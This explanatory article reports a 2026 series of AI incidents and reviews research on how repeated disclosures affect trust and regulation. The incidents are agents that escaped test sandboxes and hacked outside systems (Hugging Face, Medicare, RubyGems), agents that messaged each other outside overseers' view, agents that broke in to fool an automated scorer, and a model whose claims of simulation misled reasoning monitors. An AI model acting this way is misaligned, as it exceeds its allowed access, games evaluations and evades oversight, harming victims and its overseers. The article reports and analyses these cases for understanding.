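# How Repeated AI Incident Disclosures Shape Public Trust and Regulatory Pressure

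## AI incidents, their disclosure and the series of 2026

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, or acts outside its permitted limits in a way that could have caused harm. Most incidents reported in the news before 2026 involved ordinary products, such as a chatbot that invented court cases or a face-recognition system that identified the wrong man. A different kind of incident became public in quick succession in the summer and fall of 2026, when the leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, each acknowledged that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. In most of these cases, the developer had meant to keep the model off the internet.

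Psychologists, economists and political scientists have spent decades studying how repeated disclosures affect public trust and the pressure on governments to regulate, using accidents in other industries, chiefly chemical spills, air crashes and data breaches. The AI record is shorter, and its detail varies widely, from a 91-page outside investigation of one case to a few sentences from a spokesperson about another.

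### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in mid-2026. A model on its own only produces output such as text. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act. It receives a task, picks a step (such as running a command or opening a web page), reads the result and picks the next step, with no person in between. The agent runs behind Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

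Developers train and test agents in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that carries out the model's actions while restricting what code can run and what it can affect. Software enforces this isolation. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that nuclear plants often go further and physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

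Many of the cases below began in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of secret text on another machine and the agent has to break in and fetch it. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to find out the most that the model can do. If the model gets out of the sandbox during such a test, it has instructions to attack and fewer safeguards than the version that customers use.

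A containment failure is an incident in which a model reaches systems or networks that its developer meant to keep it from, even if it does so through a connection that a contractor left open by mistake. Other incidents involve no containment failure. Landymore reported that in March 2026 an in-house agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to people without authority to see it, but the agent was working inside the company, where Meta had put it. Tests can also produce alarming findings that are not incidents. On September 28, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did, but it had observed this in simulations, where no outsider could be harmed.

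Disclosure means making an incident known outside the firm, whether by the firm itself, a victim, an investigator, a regulator or the press. An incident series is a set of incidents in one firm or industry that become public close enough together for people to connect them. A series depends on disclosure dates, so incidents that happened months apart can form one if they are disclosed together.

Trust means willingness to rely on something without checking it oneself, and people can lose trust in a firm, an industry or a technology. An Australian official who no longer takes OpenAI's word about what its agents have done has lost trust in a firm. A hospital manager who reads about incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta within three weeks, and decides that no AI developer tests carefully, has lost trust in the industry. Someone who concludes that agents this capable will escape any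 sandbox, whoever builds it, has lost trust in the technology but may still think well of every company concerned. Pollsters who ask about "trust in AI" measure some mixture of the three.

### The Hugging Face breach

Two earlier cases became public in the spring. In March the press reported on a technical paper by researchers with ties to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group. During training, their agent had diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine. The known loss was computing time. In April Anthropic disclosed that the model Mythos had gained unauthorized access while running inside the company. According to Booth, the company realized this after a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. Booth mentions no outside victim.

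The victim was the first to report the case that set off the summer's disclosures. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models and had told the police, but it did not know whose model was involved.

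At first, OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. An alert went off inside OpenAI's network on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the attackers and explained that it had been testing both models' hacking ability internally. An update on July 28 added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

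On July 20, OpenAI published a separate account of a pre-release model that it paused after the model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The incident happened during internal use. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This is a single anonymous remark, but the company's later timeline supports it.

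On July 24 the public still did not know how long the agents had run, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. OpenAI answered most of these questions on August 26. The trouble had begun in May, during training. Late that month an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the staff who responded to an outage caused by the agents on July 5 did not recognize the significance of this. They closed some of the gaps and testing resumed, but by July 8 the agents had found new ways out. The agents then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. It had paused reinforcement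 learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were stuck on test problems that appeared to have no solution, and they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own report did not say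 how many agents were involved, but the company confirmed the count, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

This is the best evidence on any case of the year, but it has limits. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at the week from July 7 to July 13. Their remit excluded the training episodes of May and June and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The public depends on OpenAI for information about everything outside that week. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. Forlini observed that the instructions the agents received remained undisclosed.

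### Late July and August: Anthropic, AISI and Meta

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on July 23 and halted all cyber evaluations that day. By July 24 they had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. They notified the victims on July 27 and published on July 30. In each case, the model was given a capture-the-flag task and told in the prompt that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such tests.

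The harm varied between incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model broke into an application belonging to a company with no connection to the exercise, then stopped once it had identified the target as real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

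The July account was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed the relevant logs. The company also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which is worse than readers would have gathered from the July post. It revised its initial view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic has not named the companies.

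AISI's case differs because the institute had deliberately left internet access on. It was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models across 122 runs. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual traffic and found that agents had spent three days acting against real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report*, which the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) dates to August 4, lists 19 out-of-bounds actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no real-world harm and stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox, so this was an AI incident without a containment failure. AISI could not establish how far the agents took their targets to be real.

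The press reported Meta's incident on August 5, before the company disclosed it. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter who said a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and made changes there. Meta confirmed a break-in the same day and attributed it to an error by Irregular, in a statement that Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called brief and vague. A spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a "full retrospective" after the investigation. Meta did not name the victim, and accounts of the harm conflict. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the event twice in its AI incident monitor, both times with a summary written by software. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During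 Testing* (OECD, 2026) classes it as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) reports no damage.

Also on August 5, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test that Irregular ran. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, according to the explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, who by then had started a running list of such cases, labeled "accidental-cyberattacks" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had given the same explanation for its Opus 4.7 case, so the two companies' models may have attacked the same website, though neither company has identified it.

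Irregular's role complicates any reading of the series, because break-ins through one contractor's test environments are not independent evidence of how careful several developers are. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration errors and distinguishes them from the OpenAI case, in which agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. But the shared contractor does not excuse the developers, since Anthropic conceded that proper checks on its own side, as well as Irregular's, could have caught the open connection.

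Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) could fairly say that the disclosures public by August 9 showed no massive data theft or lasting damage. Later news about Opus 4.7 qualifies that judgment for one company's records.

### September and October: older events come out

Most of the cases that surfaced in the fall had happened in the spring. In September, a group of independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents working on a web-research exercise had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. A week later, three of the same researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. According to Willison, OpenAI had disclosed neither incident. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own logs and reported in early October that OpenAI agents had edited its sites, tried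 unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its database.

In May, Gemini models entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular. Google had known about the intrusions since July but disclosed them only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the models apparently retrieved no information. Google said it had not disclosed the intrusions earlier because the models had done no harm and had stopped each time they recognized a real company. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) instead emphasized Google's months of silence.

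In the Australian case, unlike most of the others, nobody had told the agent to attack anything. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), the agent was carrying out a health research task in June when it entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. The Australian government disclosed this in late September, and the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken months to come forward (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest that the government was slow as well. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later told the Australian parliament that new monitoring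 would let staff stop training if a model used the internet improperly, which suggests that the agent was in training at the time rather than serving a customer.

On September 26 Axios reported on a much larger pool of cases, and the next day Common Dreams put the figure in its headline, *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). Some of the cases involved government websites. Anthropic gave an example on October 9 in a blog post about its agents' activity, but did not name the sites. *The New York Times*, in a passage that Willison reproduces, identified one as the State Department's, where the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which officials had processed.

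The table lists the main cases of unauthorized activity from January to July in chronological order, as far as their dates are known.

| When it happened | Models and targets | Public from | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early Claude Opus 4.6; outside organizations | After August 31 | Anthropic |
| From April | Three Claude models; three organizations | July 30 | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini; three companies | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal* |
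| May | OpenAI agents; RubyGems | September | Independent researchers |
| From May | OpenAI agents; Wikimedia and other wikis | September and October | Independent researchers, then the Wikimedia Foundation |
| June | OpenAI agent; Australian Medicare portal | Late September | Australian government |
| July 8–13 | OpenAI agents; Hugging Face | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| July 25–28 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; people and software projects | August 4 | AISI |
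| Undisclosed | Muse Spark 1.1; one company | August 5 | The Information |

Six of these nine began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public knew of none of them then. They came to light because Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission prompted people to search old logs or ask questions. The cluster of disclosures from July to October therefore suggests that such incidents had gone unnoticed or unreported for half a year, but it is poor evidence that they were becoming more frequent.

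### Why the counts differ

A reader of the news in late September could have put the number of AI security incidents at about a dozen or at tens of thousands. The larger figure counts episodes that people or software have flagged in logs as suspicious and that are still under investigation. The smaller one counts only cases in which an investigation has established that a model entered or attacked someone else's system.

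In Anthropic's later review, flags far outnumbered incidents. After finding its fourth break-in, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model wrote and did. A first pass looked only for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, a little under 2 percent. Most of these flags meant only that an address appeared somewhere in the log. Claude then read the flagged transcripts, and the company found only the four incidents it already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flags.

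A single event can also produce many records. Hugging Face's investigators worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct one intrusion. Counting the attacking agents in that intrusion gives 700, while counting messages and files gives over 70,000. AISI warned that its 19 actions "were not separate incidents", since most came from one agent pursuing one line of attack. The OECD's monitor lists one Meta incident twice, so adding up its entries would count that incident as two.

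The small number can only be a minimum. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its second found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. The company also tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitors to the same conclusion. The count also depends on what companies choose to publish. Google had three confirmed intrusions on file in July but judged that they did not warrant disclosure, so for two months only its own count included them.

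## How people read an accident as a sign of wider danger

People react to both the harm an accident does and what it suggests about future accidents. Engineers and insurers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. If the public judged accidents that way, the incidents of 2026 would have drawn little attention, because they injured nobody as far as anyone knows and mostly left no lasting damage.

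The standard example is Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) considered it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and turned more people against nuclear power. Around the world, operators ran their reactors less and shut them down and restarted them more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation, so the reaction may have created some danger. By contrast, the paper lists radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious, well-documented hazards that worried the public of the 1980s rather little.

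### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, X-rays and bicycles on a range of qualities. Two groups of qualities explained much of the difference in how people saw these hazards. One was dread, which is strongest when people cannot control a hazard, did not choose it and can imagine it killing many at once. The other was unfamiliarity, meaning that the hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood even by scientists. When two hazards kill the same number of people, the public wants stricter regulation of the one it dreads more.

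These qualities help explain an accident's signal value, meaning what it suggests about future danger, apart from the harm it did. Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, compare a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. The wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands how trains crash. After the small accident, people may conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the technology, and that worse accidents will follow. Even a reassurance can have this effect. If regulators announce that a contaminant in the water supply is a very low risk compared with others, residents may infer that the regulators do not care about them. Kasperson and colleagues offer these interpretations as plausible but did not measure them.

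AI incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a more harmful accident can be a weaker sign of wider danger. OpenAI's agents took only a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but they had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system had designed and carried out. It said the attack seemed to meet OpenAI's own definition of a "critical" hacking ability, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic's models got into their victims' systems through weak passwords and services that required no login, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). One of them deleted a victim's records, so the harm was arguably worse.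 But a break-in through a weak password is weak evidence of what new models can do, and better evidence of how carefully Anthropic and its contractor set up their tests.

### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson and colleagues made signal value one part of a larger framework for tracing an accident from the event to its economic and legal effects. They borrowed the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both weakening and strengthening a signal.

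A sense of wider danger can begin with an event such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of one. Few people experience the event directly, so most rely on messengers, which risk researchers call amplification stations. These include scientists, the institution that manages the risk, news media, activist groups, public agencies, friends and co-workers. Each messenger passes on only part of the information and adds something. Heavy coverage can raise fear even when it is balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out alarming ones. Open disputes among experts make the public doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic reports can also raise fear. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. After the Hugging Face breach, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had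 left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, and the Platformer columnist compared this to science fiction.

People then interpret the accident using mental shortcuts and their own values, and they compare their interpretation with their friends'. If political groups take up the issue, their members become more fixed in their positions and less open to new information. A place or a technology can also acquire a stigma, as happened to Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump.

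The reactions then have secondary effects, including lost sales, higher insurance costs, political demands and new regulation. People notice and respond to these effects, which spreads the consequences further. In the late 1980s, Switzerland ordered the destruction of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of it, including their own product, fell by more than 25 percent.

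The searches of old logs that followed OpenAI's admission were a secondary effect of this kind, and Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to search theirs. The reaction to one event thus led to further events, which the messengers also passed on.

The framework is more useful for describing how a public reaction developed than for predicting one. Its authors called it "fledgling" and left open whether a theory built on it could forecast particular public responses. Without such forecasts, an analyst can label any strong reaction amplification after the fact, and any weak one attenuation. Calling a reaction amplified also does not imply that the public overreacted. The framework's authors deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, and they argue that a strong reaction can correct technical assessments that ignore harms such as lost confidence in institutions.

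### From one AI system to another

People may generalize more from an AI failure than from a human one. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose allotted home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology. Participants saw algorithms as more alike than people are, and the effect disappeared when the researchers told them that the algorithms had little in common.

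*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) used a story closer to the events of 2026, in which an assistant deliberately downloads malicious software at work. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the story lowered opinions of chatbot assistants in general and of human assistants by a similar amount. In the second, with 684 people, one AI's misconduct damaged the standing of all AIs, but one human's misconduct did not do the same for humans. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the participants are human themselves and know how much people vary. Such incidents may also change behavior. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes research in which people who had used several algorithms became less willing to use the others after one performed badly.

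The size of the error depends on how alike the systems are. State agencies often buy or build their algorithms separately, so a failure in Arkansas is weak evidence of a problem in Kentucky. Frontier developers use similar training methods, and in several of the 2026 cases they used the same testing contractor, so some generalization is reasonable.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, proposed that trust builds slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it, an idea that became known as the asymmetry principle. To test it, Slovic and colleagues gave participants 45 hypothetical news items about the management of a nuclear power plant. The good news included careful record keeping and a local board with the authority to close the plant, while the bad news included falsified records and employees drunk on the job. Participants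 rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers.

Slovic found that bad news affected people's trust more than good news did. He reported only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers, but *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a reanalysis of all the answers, which confirmed the result. On a scale from −7 to +7, the bad items averaged −4.73 and the good ones +3.07. Slovic's explanation was partly that bad events are more visible, since an accident or a lie happens at a definite time, while a day of safe reactor operation hardly counts as an event.

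The experiment asked participants to predict how their trust would change, which people may do badly. It also concerned nuclear power, an industry that many of them already disliked. If people accept news that fits their existing opinion and discount news that does not, bad news about nuclear power will affect their trust more than good news, even if bad news does not have a stronger effect in general.

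*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply. Respondents who distrusted the industry showed less trust than the others after both bad and good news. On nuclear power, they also considered bad news more informative than good. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a similar result from a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear opinions, for or against, interpreted events to fit those opinions. But bad news still had more effect than good on people with intermediate opinions, so prior attitudes do not fully explain why bad news has more effect.

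Eiser and two colleagues studied reactions to a real disaster rather than a hypothetical one. They had surveyed people living about 16 kilometers from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and they contacted the same people again afterward. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's attitudes before the accident were still a good predictor of their attitudes after it.

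The asymmetry in trust also depends on whether the news is about a single event or a general policy. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, first sorted Slovic's original items into these two kinds and found a weaker asymmetry for policies. They then ran a new experiment. Its results for the nuclear industry appear below as the average size of the change in trust, out of a maximum of 3.

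| News about a nuclear plant | Single event | General policy |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 1.69 |
| Bad | 1.55 | 1.68 |

A bad event had almost twice the effect of a good one, while good and bad policies had the same effect. For drug companies, which participants viewed more favorably, good policies outweighed bad ones. Only a few dozen people rated the nuclear items, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, an AI incident is a single bad event, the kind of news for which the asymmetry is most robust. A developer that wants to recover trust may do better with a lasting change in how it tests models than with one reassuring result.

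Some mistakes even raise trust. In a later experiment that Eiser and White describe, participants thought better of plant managers who shut down operations and warned residents because of an alarm that turned out to be false. Trust fell sharply only when managers missed a real danger and then concealed it. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) combined seven studies and confirmed that people judge managers by whether they can tell safe situations from dangerous ones, err on the side of caution, and are open about what happened.

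The asymmetry principle still holds in a narrower form. For example, *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) found results consistent with it among 393 student nurses considering risks in their own work. But whether a single bad event destroys trust depends on who hears about it. Eiser and White also note that their experiments tested only one event at a time, so they did not know what happens after a second, third or fourth.

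### What a series should teach a rational observer

A simple calculation gives a standard to compare real reactions against. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the AI industry is careless rather than careful. A careful industry would average one disclosed incident per quarter, and a careless one would average four. Then four incidents become public in a single quarter. These rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out the memory of earlier crises and fatigue with repeated news.

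If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number disclosed in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution. For an average of λ, the probability of exactly k disclosures is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The probability of four disclosures is about 19.5 percent for the careless industry and 1.5 percent for the careful one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors carelessness:

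4^4 × e^(−3) ≈ 12.7

By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. A 20 percent belief means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The new odds are about 3.2, or a belief of 76 percent.

Each disclosure multiplies the odds by four. The other factor, e^(−3), is about 0.05 and reflects how rarely a careless industry goes a quarter without a disclosure. A quarter with no disclosures would therefore reduce the 20 percent belief to about 1 percent, but only if no disclosures meant no incidents, which was not the case in the spring of 2026. An observer who suspects firms of hiding incidents should learn less from silence than from an accident. To that extent, the asymmetry Slovic found can be rational.

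Prior opinions can also matter without any bias. Someone who starts at 5 percent ends at 40, and someone who starts at 50 percent ends at 93, so they still disagree even though both moved in the same direction. The distrustful respondents in the study by Cvetkovich and colleagues instead disagreed with the others about how informative the news was, which amounts to using a different likelihood ratio. After the Hugging Face breach, the Platformer columnist and some of the people who replied on social media disagreed in the same way. The columnist saw the report of agents leaving notes as a red alert for regulation, while they dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt. Anyone who believes that a company would announce such an attack whether or not it was careless has no reason to change their opinion because of the announcement.

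The 76 percent result depends on what the observer assumes about reporting. Suppose the careful industry always had four incidents per quarter, most of them minor, but used to disclose only one and now discloses all four. Both industries would then average four disclosures, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the observer should stay at 20 percent. The observer would not know whether reporting had changed, but even a 10 percent chance that a careful industry would have changed its reporting this way lowers the final belief from 76 percent to 59 percent. A 50 percent chance lowers it to 32 percent.

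The calculation also assumes that the disclosures are independent. Suppose instead that the first one prompts every firm to search its old records, and that these searches add two disclosures per quarter to the average of either industry. After the first disclosure, the careless industry produces six per quarter and the careful one three, so each further disclosure only doubles the odds. The likelihood ratio becomes:

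4 × 2^3 × e^(−3) ≈ 1.6

The observer's belief rises only to 28 percent. This probably gives the series too little weight, because a careless industry has more old incidents to find. The number found is still informative if the observer knows how thoroughly and how far back each firm searched.

Irregular was involved in so many of the 2026 cases that they also can't be treated as independent, even within a single developer's record. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one outside partner built all four evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet, so those four cases should not count as independent samples.

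Incidents found by searching old records should be discounted as evidence of how often incidents happen, but not as evidence of how well developers monitor their own tests. A developer with good monitoring would have known about its break-ins without another company's scandal prompting it to look. Anthropic found its first break-ins months after they began, and its need to search old records is evidence of how well it had been monitoring its tests.

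## Whether later incidents hurt a firm more or less than the first

At least six cases involving OpenAI's agents became public between July and the end of September 2026. Eiser and White's experiments on trust stopped after a single accident, so they did not test how people react to repeated ones. Researchers who study corporate crises expect people to blame a firm more for each new failure because they remember the old ones. Research on habituation suggests that people instead get used to such news and react less each time.

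### Blame that builds up, news that wears off

Psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory concerns how people explain the causes of events. According to the summary in *The buffering effect of industry-wide crisis history during crisis* (Lee and Kim, 2016), people hold a firm more responsible for a crisis the more they think its cause was inside the firm, lasting and within the firm's control. One internet connection left open in a test environment may look like a contractor's slip. After several such cases, people may decide that the cause lies in how the company works.

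The communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs built situational crisis communication theory on these ideas. According to the theory, people assign a firm little responsibility when it is itself a victim, for example when a stranger tampers with its product. They assign more for an accident such as a technical fault, and most for deliberate misconduct. Earlier crises that people know of, known as crisis history, add to the blame in each case. Coombs (2013), in *How Theory Informs Practice*, calls this the "Velcro effect" because old crises stick to the firm. Lee and Kim give the example of BP's 2010 oil spill, which was a technical error. Under the theory, a firm can normally play down its responsibility for such an error. But BP had also spilled oil at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska in 2006, so Lee and Kim think it should have apologized or offered compensation.

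Habituation means reacting less to something the more it is repeated. People who move next to a railway line soon stop noticing the trains, though an unusual noise will still wake them. If people react to disclosures the same way, the second will get less attention than the first, and the sixth will get hardly any unless it involves a different kind of incident.

People may also react less to later incidents because they already distrust the developer, not because of fatigue. If each disclosure quadruples an observer's odds that the developer is careless, as in the earlier calculation, and we ignore the time between incidents, a belief of 20 percent rises to 50 percent after the first disclosure, 80 after the second, 94 after the third and 98 after the fourth. The fourth adds only about 4 points because the observer was already nearly certain. Anyone who measures only the reaction to the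 latest incident could mistake this distrust for indifference.

### What the crisis-history experiments measured

Coombs and his colleague Sherry Holladay ran several experiments between 1996 and 2004. Lee and Kim recount that participants blamed a firm more, and thought less of it, if they knew it had been through a similar crisis. But in follow-up tests in 2004, Coombs found no relationship between crisis history, responsibility and reputation when the crisis was a product recall caused by a technical error. A misconfigured test environment is also a technical error, so this exception matters for several of the AI cases.

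Lee and Kim's experiment tested the effects of a firm's record and its industry's record separately. They analyzed answers from 235 American students, who read about an invented online retailer. Half read that the retailer had suffered significant data leaks before, and half that it had suffered a minor one. They also read that leaks among online retailers had been either frequent and major or few and minor. Everyone then read the same news article, in which a server fault exposed the personal information of one million customers. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Each student's answers are counted twice, once under the firm's record and once under the industry's.

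| What students read about earlier leaks | Blame | Firm could have controlled the cause | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm: significant | 5.52 | 5.28 | 2.99 |
| Firm: minor | 4.87 | 5.06 | 3.68 |
| Industry: frequent and major | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.37 |
| Industry: few and minor | 5.43 | 5.38 | 3.31 |

The firm's own bad record raised blame by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and lowered its reputation by somewhat more. A bad record in the industry reduced blame, although Lee and Kim had predicted an increase. They suggest that when leaks are common across an industry, people can attribute a new one to industry-wide flaws and conclude that a single firm could have done little about it. The firm's reputation did not benefit, however. The effects of the industry's record on reputation and of the firm's own record on control, also shown in the table, were too small to distinguish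 from chance.

Firms that are blamed less for a crisis are usually thought to have better reputations. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 studies and found a correlation of −0.54 between attributed responsibility and reputation. That is strong for this kind of research, but it leaves about 70 percent of the variation in reputation unexplained. It also doesn't directly measure the effect of a firm's earlier crises.

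Lee and Kim's results may not show the effect of repetition alone, because the leaks in the bad record were more serious as well as more numerous, and no student read about a firm with a clean record. More importantly, they measured reputation only once, after the new leak, so the low rating of 2.99 may reflect the earlier leaks. If a firm's rating falls from 5 to 4 after one crisis and from 4 to 3.5 after the next, its reputation is lower after the second crisis, even though that crisis did half as much damage. The result on blame is better evidence for the Velcro effect, because those questions were about the new leak.

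A firm's record also matters only if people know about it, and the experiments ensure this by describing the record minutes before the new crisis. Eaddy's *Unearthing the Facets of Crisis History in Crisis Communication* argues that researchers have treated crisis history as one-dimensional and proposes a scale for how readily past crises come to mind. The source may matter too. *Crisis history tellers matter* (Eaddy and Jin, 2018) reports an experiment with 174 students in which a negative history could provoke more anger when the news media told it. Journalists who list the earlier cases in every story about a new AI incident, or keep running lists as Willison does, may therefore help prolong the blame.

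The effect of a later crisis may also depend on how similar it is to earlier ones. In *Examining the Effect of Crisis History and Crisis Communication Strategies*, Huang used 160 students to compare past crises of the same type as the new one with past crises of a different type. She advises managers to point out any difference in type so that people are less likely to assign more responsibility. But if people have become habituated to earlier incidents, a difference could hurt the firm, because a new type of incident is more likely to regain their attention. OpenAI could truthfully say that its agent in the Medicare case, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, had no instruction to attack anything. But people may well be more alarmed by an agent that breaks into a government portal while doing health research.

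### How an event study works

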